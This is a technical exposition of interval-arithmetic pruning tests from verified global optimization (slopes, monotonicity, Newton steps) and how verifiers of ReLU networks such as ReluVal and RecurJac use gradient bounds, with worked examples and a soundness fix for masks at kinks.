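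For functions of one variable, Ratz (1996), in *An Optimized Interval Slope Arithmetic and its Application*, proposed a replacement. It uses slopes, the ratios

$$s=\frac{f(x)-f(c)}{x-c}$$

between a fixed point $c$ and the other points $x$ of the interval. An enclosure of the slopes is usually narrower than one of the derivative, because one end of each comparison stays fixed. But it doesn't bound the derivative, so it can't show that a function is monotone. For $f(x)=x^2-4x+2$ on $[1,7]$ with $c=4$, the slope works out to $x$, so the slopes fill $[1,7]$. They are all positive, yet the function has its minimum at $x=2$.

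Slopes still give bounds on the function's values. Suppose the slopes lie in $[s_1,s_2]$ with $s_1<0<s_2$, and $f(c)$ is above the incumbent $\bar f$. Then $f$ must exceed $\bar f$ at every point of the interval between

$$c-\frac{f(c)-\bar f}{s_2}\quad\text{and}\quad c-\frac{f(c)-\bar f}{s_1},$$

and the program deletes those points. This is Hansen's linear method in one variable, with slopes in place of derivatives.

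When all the slopes are positive, the program can prune even without a good incumbent. One of Ratz's examples is $f(x)=\tfrac12x^2$ on $[-1,4]$. The derivative ranges over $[-1,4]$, so the monotonicity test fails. With $c=1.5$, the slopes lie in $[0.25,\,2.75]$. Going left from $c$ to $-1$ lowers the function by at least $0.25\times2.5=0.625$, from 1.125 to at most 0.5. Since no slope exceeds 2.75, the function is above 0.5 everywhere to the right of 1.273. The program deletes those points, more than half of the interval.

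In a verifier with its threshold at zero, this pruning would discard points based on their value. If the margin is negative or zero at $c$ or at the endpoint, that point is a counterexample. Otherwise, every deleted point has a positive margin.

Ratz compared the two tests in otherwise identical programs. On $x^2/20-\cos x+2$ over $[-20,20]$, pruning reduced the function evaluations from 150 to 58, the derivative or slope evaluations from 75 to 29, and the bisections from 37 to 1. On a quartic polynomial that Hansen had used, function evaluations fell from 956 to 488 and bisections from 238 to 12. Over a larger test set, pruning saved an average of more than 30% in time and evaluations. Neither program had a concavity test or a Newton step, which might have removed some of the same points.

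The advantage did not carry over to functions of many variables. Markót and Schichl compared a version that used gradients with one that used slopes, keeping the second-order part the same. The gradient version could run the monotonicity test on every box immediately, whereas the slope version could run it only after its second-order calculation produced a gradient enclosure. Of the 101 functions both versions solved, the gradient version was faster on 26, by 38% on average, and slower on 9. It also solved one additional function, which had more than 20 variables. This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of the monotonicity test in a modern solver, although the choice between gradients and slopes also affected the bounds on $f$.

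### Pruning against a known minimum

Tapamo Kahou (2005), in *Some new Acceleration Mechanisms in Verified Global Optimization*, added a different pruning test to a solver that already had the monotonicity, concavity and Newton tests. Let $F_i$ enclose $f$ on the slice of the box where $x_i=\hat x_i$, let $G_i$ enclose the $i$th partial derivative on the box, and let $[f^*]$ be an interval known to contain the minimum value. The program replaces $X_i$ by

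$$X_i\cap\left(\hat x_i-\frac{F_i-[f^*]}{G_i}\right).$$

This looks like a Newton step, but it searches for points where $f$ takes the minimum value instead of points where the gradient is zero. It needs no second derivatives, and because the monotonicity test has already computed $G_i$, the only extra work is one enclosure of $f$ on the slice.

One of Tapamo Kahou's examples amounts to a small verification problem, showing that $f(x)=x_1^2-2x_1+2x_2+2$ has no zero on $[0,2]\times[0,2]$. Interval arithmetic bounds $f$ by $[-2,10]$, which includes zero. But on the slice $x_1=1$, $f$ lies in $[1,5]$, and its derivative with respect to $x_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$ on the whole box, so a zero would need $x_1\le0.5$ or $x_1\ge1.5$. Applying the test again to each of these pieces rules out both. Since $f$ is continuous and positive at the center, it is positive on the whole box.

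The new test reduced running time by about 25% on average across 18 test problems. The hardest problem took 27.6 hours without it and 14.5 hours with it, and the number of Hessian evaluations (enclosures of the matrix of second derivatives) fell from about 2.4 million to 1.0 million. On a few problems the test made almost no difference.

When the solver was given the minimum value in advance, the average saving rose to about 40%. On one problem, L11, it rose from 12% to 86%. A network verifier is also given its threshold at the start, so these larger savings are probably the better guide to how much such a test could save in verification.

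### The Newton step on large and small boxes

The Newton step takes the most computation of the tests, and it often leaves every side of a large box unchanged because second derivatives usually vary widely over such a box. When a Newton step had no effect on a box, the solver in Ibraev's *A new parallel method for verified global optimization* (2001) skipped the step on the parts of that box for the next $t$ rounds.

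On 27 functions, skipping one round reduced running time by 5% on average, while skipping three rounds increased it by 18%. The increase came from the Goldstein–Price function, which has only two variables and whose running time rose from 84 to 538 seconds. Without it, skipping three rounds would have saved about 3%. Failed Newton steps therefore wasted little time on these functions, but postponing the step for too long could occasionally add a lot of running time.

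Near a minimizer, the Newton step can prevent the clusters of small boxes that the other tests leave behind. Markót and Schichl's program, in the fifth row of the table, uses it for this purpose. The program finds an approximate minimizer by local search, places a large box around it, and applies a Newton step. If the result lies strictly inside the box, the box contains exactly one stationary point, and the program can discard everything in the box except a tiny box around that point. If the step fails, the program tries a box 10,000 times narrower and then looks for the largest size in between that works.

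This let the solver handle ten more functions, all with more than five variables. They turned out to be convex, and the Newton step worked on the entire initial box, so a large box is not always an obstacle. Earlier versions missed this because they applied the Newton step only to boxes in the interior of the initial box. Bisection needs at least two cuts in every variable to produce such a box, which means at least 40 cuts with 20 variables.

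If a problem had only artificial bounds, the new version could extend the box slightly past them. A network verifier usually can't do this, because its input limits are part of the property it checks.

In *New Results on Gap-Treating Techniques in Extended Interval Newton Gauss-Seidel Steps*, Ratz compared Hansen's practice of using only the largest gap left by a Newton step with his own method of using every gap. Both versions included all four of Hansen's tests, and the ten functions with full results have 2 to 10 variables. When both versions used the same rule for choosing which side to split, using every gap reduced the average time by about 22% but roughly doubled the number of boxes the program had to store.

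On a Levy function of ten variables, function evaluations rose from 239 to 391, but gradient evaluations fell from 200 to 101 and Hessian evaluations from 74 to 34. The time fell by 24%. On a Hartman function of six variables, the time rose by 9% despite fewer Hessian evaluations. Part of the average gain may be unrelated to gaps, because Ratz's method also bisects a side when the Newton step can't restrict it at all.

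### The cost of second derivatives

The amount of computation a Hessian enclosure needs depends on how the program differentiates. Forward differentiation computes the derivatives alongside the function. Backward differentiation starts from the result and works back to the inputs, as in neural network training. For $n$ variables, Ratz estimates the computation for each enclosure, measured in function evaluations, as follows.

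| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $n$ | at most 4 |
| Hessian | $n(n+1)/2$ | $n$ |

With five variables, as in the aircraft networks of the verification competition, computing a Hessian takes as much work as 15 function evaluations in forward mode or 5 in backward mode. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-100 classifier, it takes about 4.7 million evaluations in forward mode or 3,072 in backward mode, while a gradient in backward mode still takes no more than 4. In the run that used only the largest gap on the ten-variable Levy function, the 74 Hessians would account for about 65% of the work in forward mode and 42% in backward mode. The Newton step must also invert an $n\times n$ matrix, which normally takes on the order of $n^3$ operations.

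Ibraev points out that the concavity test takes almost no extra computation once the solver has computed the Hessian for a Newton step. None of these experiments measures the test's separate contribution, and Markót and Schichl's solver did not use it.

A solver can compute fewer Hessians by first running the tests that take less computation. *INTLAB implementation of an interval global optimization algorithm* (Pál and Csendes, 2008) describes a solver with all four tests that cuts each box into three and applies the cutoff and monotonicity tests to each part. It computes a Hessian only if exactly one part survives. On the six-variable Hartman function, it needed 1,038 function evaluations and 756 gradients but only 27 Hessians. By Ratz's forward formula, the Hessians would be about 9% of the work.

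The number of Hessians can still grow quickly with the number of variables. When the variables increased from 5 to 10, it rose only from 8 to 12 on Levy functions, but from 32 ($2^5$) to 1,024 ($2^{10}$) on the Schwefel 3.7 function.

Pál and Csendes note that their solver can also handle nonsmooth functions if it skips the concavity test and the Newton step. On a ReLU network, the monotonicity test would need an enclosure of the generalized gradient.

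## ReluVal: the monotonicity test in a network verifier

Wang and colleagues built a version of the monotonicity test into ReluVal, their 2018 verifier for ReLU networks. They tried ReluVal mainly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five possible advisories, and the lowest score marks the best one. On average ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier verifier built around a logic solver. ReluVal took about four hours to prove one property that Reluplex had not settled after five days.

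### Bounding the gradient backward

ReluVal first carries linear bounds forward through the network, as in the $2x-x$ example. At each ReLU it also records a mask, an interval containing the ReLU's slope everywhere on the box. The mask is $[0,0]$ if the ReLU's input is never positive on the box, $[1,1]$ if it is never negative, and $[0,1]$ if the bounds allow both signs.

A backward pass then turns the masks into bounds on the gradient, using backpropagation with intervals in place of numbers. It starts with the weights of the output layer, multiplies them by the masks of the last hidden layer, multiplies the result by that layer's weight matrix, and repeats the last two steps for each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs.

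Take a network with inputs $x$ and $y$ and output

$$f(x,y)=x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y).$$

Suppose the network produces the first term as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)-3$, which equals $x$ whenever $x\ge-3$. On the box $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$, the input $x+3$ is always positive, so its mask is $[1,1]$. The other two ReLUs have inputs ranging over $[-2,2]$, so their masks are $[0,1]$. The backward pass gives

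$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\in 1+2\,[0,1]+[0,1]=[1,4],\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\in 2\,[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,2].$$

The output therefore rises with $x$ throughout the box, while its dependence on $y$ remains unclear.

As with Hansen's polynomials, the result depends on how the function is written. If the network produced $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the interval for the $x$-derivative would widen to $[0,5]$, and the program could no longer prove that $f$ is strictly increasing in $x$. This happens because the backward pass lets each $[0,1]$ mask vary independently. Later methods bound the gradient more tightly.

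### Choosing a split and avoiding one

ReluVal uses the gradient intervals for two purposes. The first is to choose which input to bisect. For a single output with derivative intervals $[\underline g_j,\overline g_j]$, it ranks the inputs by

$$S_j=\max\big(|\underline g_j|,|\overline g_j|\big)\,w(X_j),$$

where $w(X_j)$ is the width of the $j$th interval. This number, the smear, limits how much the output can change as one input crosses its whole interval. In the example the smear is $4\times2=8$ for $x$ and $2\times2=4$ for $y$, so the program would bisect $x$.

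Wang and colleagues credit the smear to Kearfott, citing his book on rigorous global search and his paper with Manuel Novoa on INTBIS, an interval Newton and bisection program. They do not cite Hansen, and they give no source for their monotonicity rule. They may have found the rule in the interval literature or derived it themselves, since it is easy to see once one has bounds on the derivatives.

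The paper's pseudocode for choosing the split differs from its formula. It multiplies each input's width by only the upper end of the derivative interval, without taking an absolute value. For $-f$, the derivative intervals are $[-4,-1]$ and $[-2,1]$, so the pseudocode scores $x$ at $-2$ and $y$ at $2$ and bisects $y$, although $x$ has twice the influence. A poor choice of split can slow verification, but it cannot make the result wrong.

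ReluVal also uses the gradient intervals to test for monotonicity. If the derivative of an output with respect to $x_j$ keeps its sign on the box, ReluVal replaces the interval $X_j$ with its two endpoints. Wang and colleagues argue that no value in between can violate the property unless one of the endpoints does. The program then never has to bisect that input again. Checking the signs takes almost no extra work because ReluVal already computes the gradient intervals for the smear.

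Suppose we want to prove that $f<6$. On $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$, ReluVal's forward pass gives an upper bound of 7, which is too high. Bisecting $x$ doesn't help at first, because the bound on the right half is still 7. Replacing $x$ by its endpoints proves the property immediately. When $x=-1$, neither $x+y$ nor $x-y$ is ever positive, so $f=-1$. When $x=1$, neither is ever negative, so $f=4+y\le5$. Fixing $x$ at either endpoint determines whether each ReLU is active, and the bounds on both faces are exact.

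### How much the rule saved

Wang and colleagues measured how much each of ReluVal's three main techniques improved on plain interval arithmetic with repeated bisection. Depth is the number of successive bisections that lead to a box. The entries are percentage reductions.

| Technique | Greatest depth | Average depth | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
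| Splitting by influence | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity rule | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Monotonicity contributed by far the least. It still reduced running time much more than depth, which is plausible because the number of boxes can double with each level. In a full tree of bisections 50 levels deep, cutting the depth by 0.497% removes about a quarter of a level, or about 16% of the boxes. Real search trees are uneven, so this calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that the rule saved more time when the average depth was high.

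The 96.04% for splitting by influence may overstate the technique's benefit. The table presents it as an average, but the text describes it as the technique's largest saving compared with splitting the inputs in a fixed order. Even so, the same gradient intervals seem to have helped far more in choosing splits than in avoiding them.

The network is piecewise linear, which probably explains some of this. On a small box where every mask is $[0,0]$ or $[1,1]$, the network is linear and the symbolic bounds are exact (apart from rounding), so knowing the sign of a derivative adds nothing. On a large box, most masks may be $[0,1]$, and then the derivative intervals usually contain zero. The rule can help only on boxes between these extremes. ReluVal also removes less of a box than Hansen's test would, so the 16.91% comes from a weaker test than his.

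### Two faces, one face or none

In the earlier example with the property $f<6$, suppose the initial box is $[-2,2]\times[-2,2]$. The margin is $m=6-f$, and its $x$-derivative on the smaller box lies in $[-4,-1]$. ReluVal checks both faces $x=-1$ and $x=1$, although checking $x=1$ would be enough because the margin decreases as $x$ grows.

Hansen's test would discard the smaller box without checking either face, because the initial box extends to the right of $x=1$. The property is false, but the violation at $(2,2)$, where $f=10$, is in another box.

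(A complete search would not need the smaller box at all. The same derivative bounds hold on the initial box, so Hansen's test would immediately reduce it to the face $x=2$, where $f=8+y$. ReluVal would reduce it to two faces.)

The difference grows with the number of monotone inputs. If $k$ inputs are monotone, replacing each by both endpoints leaves $2^k$ pieces to check, which would be 32 corners if all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network were monotone. Keeping only the endpoint where the margin is lower leaves one piece for any $k$, and discarding by location can leave none.

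ReluVal uses both endpoints because it accepts properties that set both a lower and an upper limit on an output. A rising output comes closest to its lower limit at one endpoint and to its upper limit at the other. When the property is a single inequality, the second endpoint is unnecessary.

Keeping one face would not have interfered with ReluVal's optional list of safe sub-boxes, because a safe face still proves the entire box safe, but Hansen's stronger rule would have. In one test that Wang and colleagues report, the distance to the other aircraft ranged from 400 to 10,000, the other four inputs were fixed, and the network was supposed to advise a strong right turn. ReluVal cut the range into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe. All the safe pieces lay below a distance of about 6,402, and there were violations above it. If the margin falls steadily with distance, Hansen's test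 would go directly to 10,000 and find a violation there. This would refute the property with one evaluation, but it would not show that the network is safe below about 6,402.

### Kinks on the edge of a box

On a ReLU network, combining Hansen's test with ReluVal's masks exactly as Wang and colleagues define them can give a wrong answer.

The margin $m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-0.1$ equals $|x|-0.1$. On the initial box $[-1,1]$ it is negative near zero, so the property is false. If the program bisects at zero, then on $[0,1]$ the input of the first ReLU is never negative and that of the second is never positive, so the masks are $[1,1]$ and $[0,0]$ and the derivative is exactly 1. The left end, zero, is not on the edge of the initial box, so Hansen's test deletes all of $[0,1]$. On $[-1,0]$ the derivative is $-1$, and the test deletes that box too. The list is then empty, so the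 program reports that it has proved the property, even though the property is false.

The minimizer sits at the kink, which is also the boundary between the boxes. Each box's masks give the slope only on its own side of zero. This could not happen with a continuous derivative, because the derivative at zero would have to be both 1 and $-1$. ReluVal is not affected, since it keeps the endpoint $x=0$ and finds the violation there.

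A small change to the masks makes Hansen's test sound. The program should use $[1,1]$ only if the lower bound on the ReLU's input is positive, and $[0,0]$ only if the upper bound is negative. In every other case, including a bound of exactly zero, it should use $[0,1]$. In the example, both masks then become $[0,1]$ on each half, the derivative interval is $[-1,1]$, and the program keeps the boxes.

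The proof uses the generalized gradient. Suppose the backward pass with these stricter masks gives an interval $[\underline g_i,\overline g_i]$ for the $i$th derivative of $m$ on a box $X$, with $\underline g_i>0$. Let $y$ be any point of $X$ that is not on the initial box's lower face in coordinate $i$. We show that $y$ is not a global minimizer.

Let $e_i$ be the unit vector in the $x_i$ direction, and let $y'=y-te_i$ for a small $t>0$. The point $y'$ may lie outside $X$, but it is still in the initial box if $t is small enough. Every ReLU with mask $[1,1]$ has a positive input at $y$, and every ReLU with mask $[0,0]$ has a negative input there. By continuity, these inputs keep their signs near $y$. The mask $[0,1]$ is correct everywhere. So for small enough $t$, the masks and the derivative bounds computed from them remain valid on the whole segment from $y$ to $y'$.

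Lebourg's mean value theorem extends the ordinary mean value theorem to functions with kinks. It guarantees a point $z$ on the segment and a vector $\zeta$ in the generalized gradient at $z$ such that

$$m(y)-m(y')=\zeta^\top(y-y')=t\,\zeta_i .$$

The generalized chain rule gives a set that contains the generalized gradient, and the interval backward pass encloses that set. Hence $\zeta_i\ge\underline g_i$, and

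$$m(y')\le m(y)-t\,\underline g_i<m(y).$$

The point $y'$ has a lower margin, so $y$ is not a global minimizer. The program can delete every point of $X$ except those on the initial box's lower face. The same argument applies when $\overline g_i<0$, with the direction reversed.

For ReLU networks, the inequality also follows without derivatives. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=s\,(b-a)$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1, with $s=1$ if both are positive and $s=0$ if both are negative. Applying this layer by layer expresses $m(y)-m(y')$ as a product of weight matrices, slopes that lie within the masks, and $y-y'$. The backward pass therefore bounds the slope between any two points of the segment, which gives the inequality.

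### Properties that compare outputs

Some ACAS Xu properties limit a single score. One requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay at or below 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Others, like the one about the strong right turn, compare scores, and for these it is not enough that each score is monotone.

Suppose a network has one input in $[0,1]$ and two outputs,

$$F_1=x,\qquad F_2=3x-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-0.7,$$

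and the property is $F_1>F_2$. Neither output ever decreases. $F_2$ climbs with slope 3 until $x=0.5$ and then stays at 0.8. At $x=0$ the outputs are 0 and $-0.7$, and at $x=1$ they are 1 and 0.8, so the property holds at both endpoints. But at $x=0.5$ they are 0.5 and 0.8. $F_2$ is the larger output for every $x$ between 0.35 and 0.8, and a program that checked only the endpoints would miss the violation.

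The sign test must therefore use the derivative of the difference. Here the derivative of $F_1-F_2$ lies in $1-3+3\,[0,1]=[-2,1]$, which contains zero, so the test correctly fails.

Wang and colleagues state their rule for the derivative of one output $F_i$. The rule is sound for comparisons if the program first merges the results from the two endpoints into one range per output. In the example, the merged ranges $[0,1]$ and $[-0.7,0.8]$ overlap, so the program would correctly reach no conclusion. But merging discards information that could have proved a true property. If the program instead checks the property separately at each endpoint, as seems likely from the argument about violations, the rule is unsound for comparisons.

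Applying the test to the difference between two outputs takes no more work than applying it to one, because the backward pass starts from the difference between their rows of output weights. This is better than subtracting two finished derivative intervals, because shared terms cancel. For example, if both outputs contain $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the mask is $[0,1]$, subtracting the intervals leaves $5\,[0,1]-5\,[0,1]=[-5,5]$ times the derivative of $h$, whereas subtracting the weights first removes the term. The general method of Bunel and colleagues, who add the property to the network as extra final layers with a single output, would cancel the shared terms automatically.

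With five advisories, the program has four margins to check, one against each rival. An input may lower the margin against one rival and raise it against another, so the program may have to keep a different face of the box for each. If all four margins rise with the input, their minimum does too, and one face is enough for the whole property.

### Later verifiers

Descriptions of ReluVal soon omitted the monotonicity rule. Bunel and colleagues present ReluVal as a branch-and-bound method with symbolic bounds and gradient-based splitting, and do not mention the rule. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with working Julia code, reimplements ReluVal. The code keeps the masks and the smear, summing the smear over all outputs, but its main loop only bounds each box, tests its midpoint and bisects it, and never replaces an interval by its endpoints.

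Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced ReluVal's successor, Neurify, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Neurify splits ReLUs instead of inputs and uses gradients only to decide which ReLU to split first. They do not mention the monotonicity rule. Neurify was about 20 times faster than ReluVal on the ACAS Xu properties, largely because it keeps a sloping linear bound where ReluVal would use a constant. The monotonicity rule had saved 17%, a small enough gain by comparison that it would have been easy to drop.

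Splitting on a ReLU also creates a mathematical obstacle, because each piece is a box cut by the surface where that ReLU's input is zero. Moving an input toward its endpoint can cross this surface before reaching a face of the box, so checking the faces is no longer enough. Hansen's stronger rule has the same problem here as with $|x|$, but stricter masks can't fix it this time, because the boundary between the two pieces is the kink itself and using the safe mask $[0,1]$ for the ReLU would undo the split. A program could keep the cutting surface as an additional face, but it would then have to search a slanted surface instead of a box.

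Verifiers that still split the input do not face this obstacle, but their published procedures also omit the test. Bunel and colleagues' simplest method bisects the longest side. Their better method, BaBSB, tries a bisection in every dimension, quickly estimates the lower bound on both halves, and chooses the dimension whose worse half has the best bound. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a loop that estimates each input's influence on the property and cuts the most influential one into $k$ equal parts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines an input split as a partition of the input set, typically by bisection along one dimension. Splitting continues until every piece is proved or a counterexample is found.

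The settings for α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, follow the same pattern. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* lists the options the verifier's developers chose for the aircraft networks. The verifier splits inputs, bounds up to 1,000 boxes at a time with CROWN, and switches to a tighter bound and another splitting method if the search takes too long. None of the options concerns the sign of a derivative. The developers have since added a way to shrink boxes, but it uses linear bounds on the output.

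Later verifiers kept the idea of ranking inputs by influence but apparently dropped the sign test. One practical reason may be that they no longer have derivative bounds available. The coefficients of CROWN's linear bounds can be used to rank inputs, but a bound can have a positive slope even where the function is decreasing. On $[-1,2]$, for instance, CROWN's upper bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is $\tfrac13x+\tfrac43$, although the function decreases until $x=0$. To use the sign test, a verifier would have to run a separate backward pass to bound the gradient.

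The monotonicity test remains useful even with better bounds on the output. For example, let $f=y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, which equals $\max(x,y)$, on $[0,1]\times[0,1]$, and let the property be $f<1.2$. The input of the ReLU ranges over $[-1,1]$, and the tightest line above the ReLU there is $\tfrac12(x-y+1)$. This gives $f\le\tfrac12(x+y+1)\le1.5$, which is too weak to prove the property. Bisecting $x$, $y$ and $x$ in turn proves it after seven boxes. The masks give $[0,1]$ for both derivatives, so $f$ never decreases as either input grows, and its maximum is at the corner $(1,1)$. One evaluation there gives $f=1$ and proves the property without splitting.

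Monotonicity has recently returned in another form. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build networks as the difference $\Phi_+-\Phi_-$ of two subnetworks that never decrease in any input. On a box with lowest corner $\underline x$ and highest corner $\overline x$, the output must lie between

$$\Phi_+(\underline x)-\Phi_-(\overline x)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi_+(\overline x)-\Phi_-(\underline x).$$

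For any number of inputs, evaluating both subnetworks at two corners therefore gives an enclosure, and the program does not need to find where the network is monotone.

The enclosure is usually not exact, because the two subnetworks reach their extremes at different corners. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-|x-1|$ on $[0,2]$, whose true range is $[0,1]$. Writing it as $x-2\max(x-1,0)$ gives $[-2,2]$, while $\min(x,1)-\max(x-1,0)$ gives $[-1,1]$. No other such decomposition gives a width below 2, because the enclosure must be at least as wide as the total of all rises and falls, and $f$ rises by 1 and then falls by 1.

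Penalizing the width during training can push the network toward a good decomposition, and in tests it brought the width to within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. On deep networks the enclosures were tighter than CROWN's and only 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, a slower version of CROWN that optimizes its bounds. They were also orders of magnitude faster to compute than either method's. Prediction accuracy was slightly lower than an ordinary network's in six of seven comparisons, by at most about 0.01 in $R^2$. The method needs a network trained in this form, whereas ReluVal's sign test works on any ReLU network, including one that someone else trained.

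## RecurJac and later Jacobian bounds: excluding stationary points

ReluVal multiplies intervals layer by layer, so many of its derivative intervals contain zero even when the derivative never changes sign. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) computes narrower intervals for every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input.

### Working backward through the layers

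For a network with $H$ layers, the Jacobian is the product

$$\nabla f(x)=W^{(H)}\,\Sigma^{(H-1)}\,W^{(H-1)}\cdots\Sigma^{(1)}\,W^{(1)}.$$

The $W$ matrices hold the weights, and each $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation functions' slopes at $x$. The weights are fixed, so only the slopes are uncertain.

RecurJac first uses CROWN or a similar method to bound the input to each activation function, then turns these bounds into a range of slopes for each function. For ReLUs, the ranges are the same as ReluVal's masks. A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope $\alpha$ instead of 0 on the negative side, so its range is $\alpha$, 1 or $[\alpha,1]$. The hyperbolic tangent is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. If its input lies in $[-1,2]$, its slope lies between about 0.07 (at 2) and 1 (at 0).

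The program then works backward from the output. After the first step, each entry is a sum of terms $W_{jr}\,\sigma'_r\,W_{rk}$, where $\sigma'_r$ is the slope at neuron $r$. For a lower bound, the program takes the smallest slope where the product of the two weights is positive and the largest slope where it is negative.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed Fast-Lip, which carries intervals for the derivatives through every layer. This is essentially the same calculation as ReluVal's backward pass. RecurJac improves on Fast-Lip wherever the sign of an intermediate derivative is known.

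For example, let

$$f=\tfrac12h_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-2),\qquad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$$

on the box $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$. The ReLU in $h_1$ is always active. Let $s$ be the slope of the outer ReLU and $t$ the slope of the ReLU in $h_2$. Both can be anywhere in $[0,1]$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $h_1$ is $\tfrac12+s$, and with respect to $h_2$ it is $s$. Since $h_1$ rises with $x$ and $h_2$ falls, the chain rule gives

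$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\left(\tfrac12+s\right)-s\,t .$$

Multiplying intervals gives $[\tfrac12,\tfrac32]-[0,1]=[-\tfrac12,\tfrac32]$, which leaves the sign open. The lower end would require $s=0$ in the first term and $s=1$ in the second.

RecurJac uses the fact that $s$ is never negative, so the derivative is smallest at $t=1$ for every value of $s$. Setting $t=1$ gives the lower bound $\tfrac12+s-s=\tfrac12$, and setting $t=0$ gives the upper bound $\tfrac32$. The interval $[\tfrac12,\tfrac32]$ is exact and proves that $f$ increases with $x$.

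In a larger network, fixing these slopes lets the program multiply two neighboring weight matrices into one. This leaves a similar problem with one fewer layer, and the program repeats the procedure. Where an intermediate derivative might have either sign, the program uses intervals instead. RecurJac takes at most $H$ times as much computation as Fast-Lip.

The direction of multiplication also affects the running time. In the example, multiplying intervals from the inputs toward the output would have given the exact range too, but a classifier usually has far more inputs than outputs, so starting at the inputs takes much more computation. On a 10-layer image classifier, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds working backward and between one and five hours working forward.

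### Regions without stationary points

Zhang and colleagues used their bounds to find regions where a network's gradient is never zero. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each hidden layer had 20 leaky ReLUs with $\alpha=0.3$, and every network reached over 96% accuracy. They chose 500 images of the digit 1 that all the networks classified correctly and bounded the gradient of the score for "1" on a region around each image. For each image they recorded the largest radius at which at least one entry of the gradient was certain to keep its sign, measuring the radius both by Euclidean distance and by the largest change in any pixel.

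With two layers, the radius was infinite, so the score had no stationary point anywhere. With more layers, the average radius fell steadily.

The leaky ReLUs help explain the infinite radius. In a two-layer network, the derivative with respect to one pixel is a sum of 20 fixed numbers, each multiplied by a slope between 0.3 and 1. If the positive numbers add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-N$, the derivative is at least $0.3P-N$. It is positive everywhere if $P$ is more than about 3.3 times $N$, and only one of the 784 pixels needs to satisfy this condition or the same condition with $P$ and $N$ swapped. With ordinary ReLUs, the derivative's interval over all inputs would be $[-N,P]$, which always contains zero.

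Zhang and colleagues took the shrinking radius as a sign that the best adversarial example, the smallest change that alters the label, is harder to find in deeper networks. But these networks almost certainly have no point of zero gradient at any depth. The gradient starts as a nonzero row of output weights. Multiplying it by a diagonal matrix of slopes, all at least 0.3, cannot make it zero. Nor can multiplying it by a $20\times20$ weight matrix of full rank, or by the first $20\times784$ matrix if its rows are independent. Trained weights are very unlikely to fail these conditions. The gradient is therefore nonzero wherever it exists, and the radius must shrink for other reasons. Each entry of the gradient may change sign somewhere in the region without all the entries being zero at once, and the bounds also loosen with depth.

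This experiment checks the same condition as Hansen's monotonicity test, that one derivative interval excludes zero. Zhang and colleagues used it to describe a network, not to prune a search. A verifier could use it for pruning by bounding the gradient of the margin instead of the gradient of a single score. RecurJac would first need the stricter masks described for ReluVal because, like ReluVal, it treats a ReLU as active when the lower bound on its input is exactly zero.

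### Bounding the margin by its slopes

Derivative bounds can also prove a box safe directly. Let $c$ be the center of the box, $r_i$ its half-widths and $M_i$ the largest absolute value in the $i$th derivative interval of the margin $m$. By the mean value theorem, or Lebourg's version of it for functions with kinks, every point $x$ of the box satisfies

$$m(x)\ge m(c)-\sum_i M_i\,r_i .$$

Suppose $m(c)=0.7$, the derivative intervals are $[-1,2]$ and $[0,1]$, and both half-widths are 0.2. The margin is then at least $0.7-2(0.2)-1(0.2)=0.1$ throughout the box, so the box is safe and can be discarded using this lower bound. The monotonicity test could only have reduced the box to the face where $x_2$ is smallest.

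If $m(c)$ were 0.5, the lower bound would be $-0.1$ and the box would remain. Hansen's linear method could still remove most of it using the same derivative intervals. If $t_1$ is the offset from the center along $x_1$, the margin is at least $0.3+2t_1$ to the left of the center and $0.3-t_1$ to the right. Only points with $t_1$ between $-0.2$ and $-0.15$ could violate the property, and they make up one eighth of the box.

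Weng et al. and Zhang et al. used the inequality to find how far an image can change before its label might change. They combined the derivative bounds into a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that the margins at two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. The label cannot change within a distance of $m(c)/L$ from $c$, as long as $L$ is valid throughout that radius.

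Zhang and colleagues improved this by using smaller constants near the center. Suppose $L=1$ is valid up to a radius of 0.1 and $L=3$ up to 0.2. Using $L=3$ throughout gives a bound of $0.2\times3=0.6$ on how far the margin can fall, while using each constant over its own stage lowers the bound to $0.1\times1+0.1\times3=0.4$. If $m(c)=0.5$, only the second bound proves the whole region safe.

With 30 such stages, RecurJac certified an average change of 0.086 per pixel on a four-layer MNIST network trained to resist attacks, compared with 0.053 for Fast-Lip. On a three-layer network with ordinary training, the figures were 0.029 and 0.024. (These are averages over 100 images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target.)

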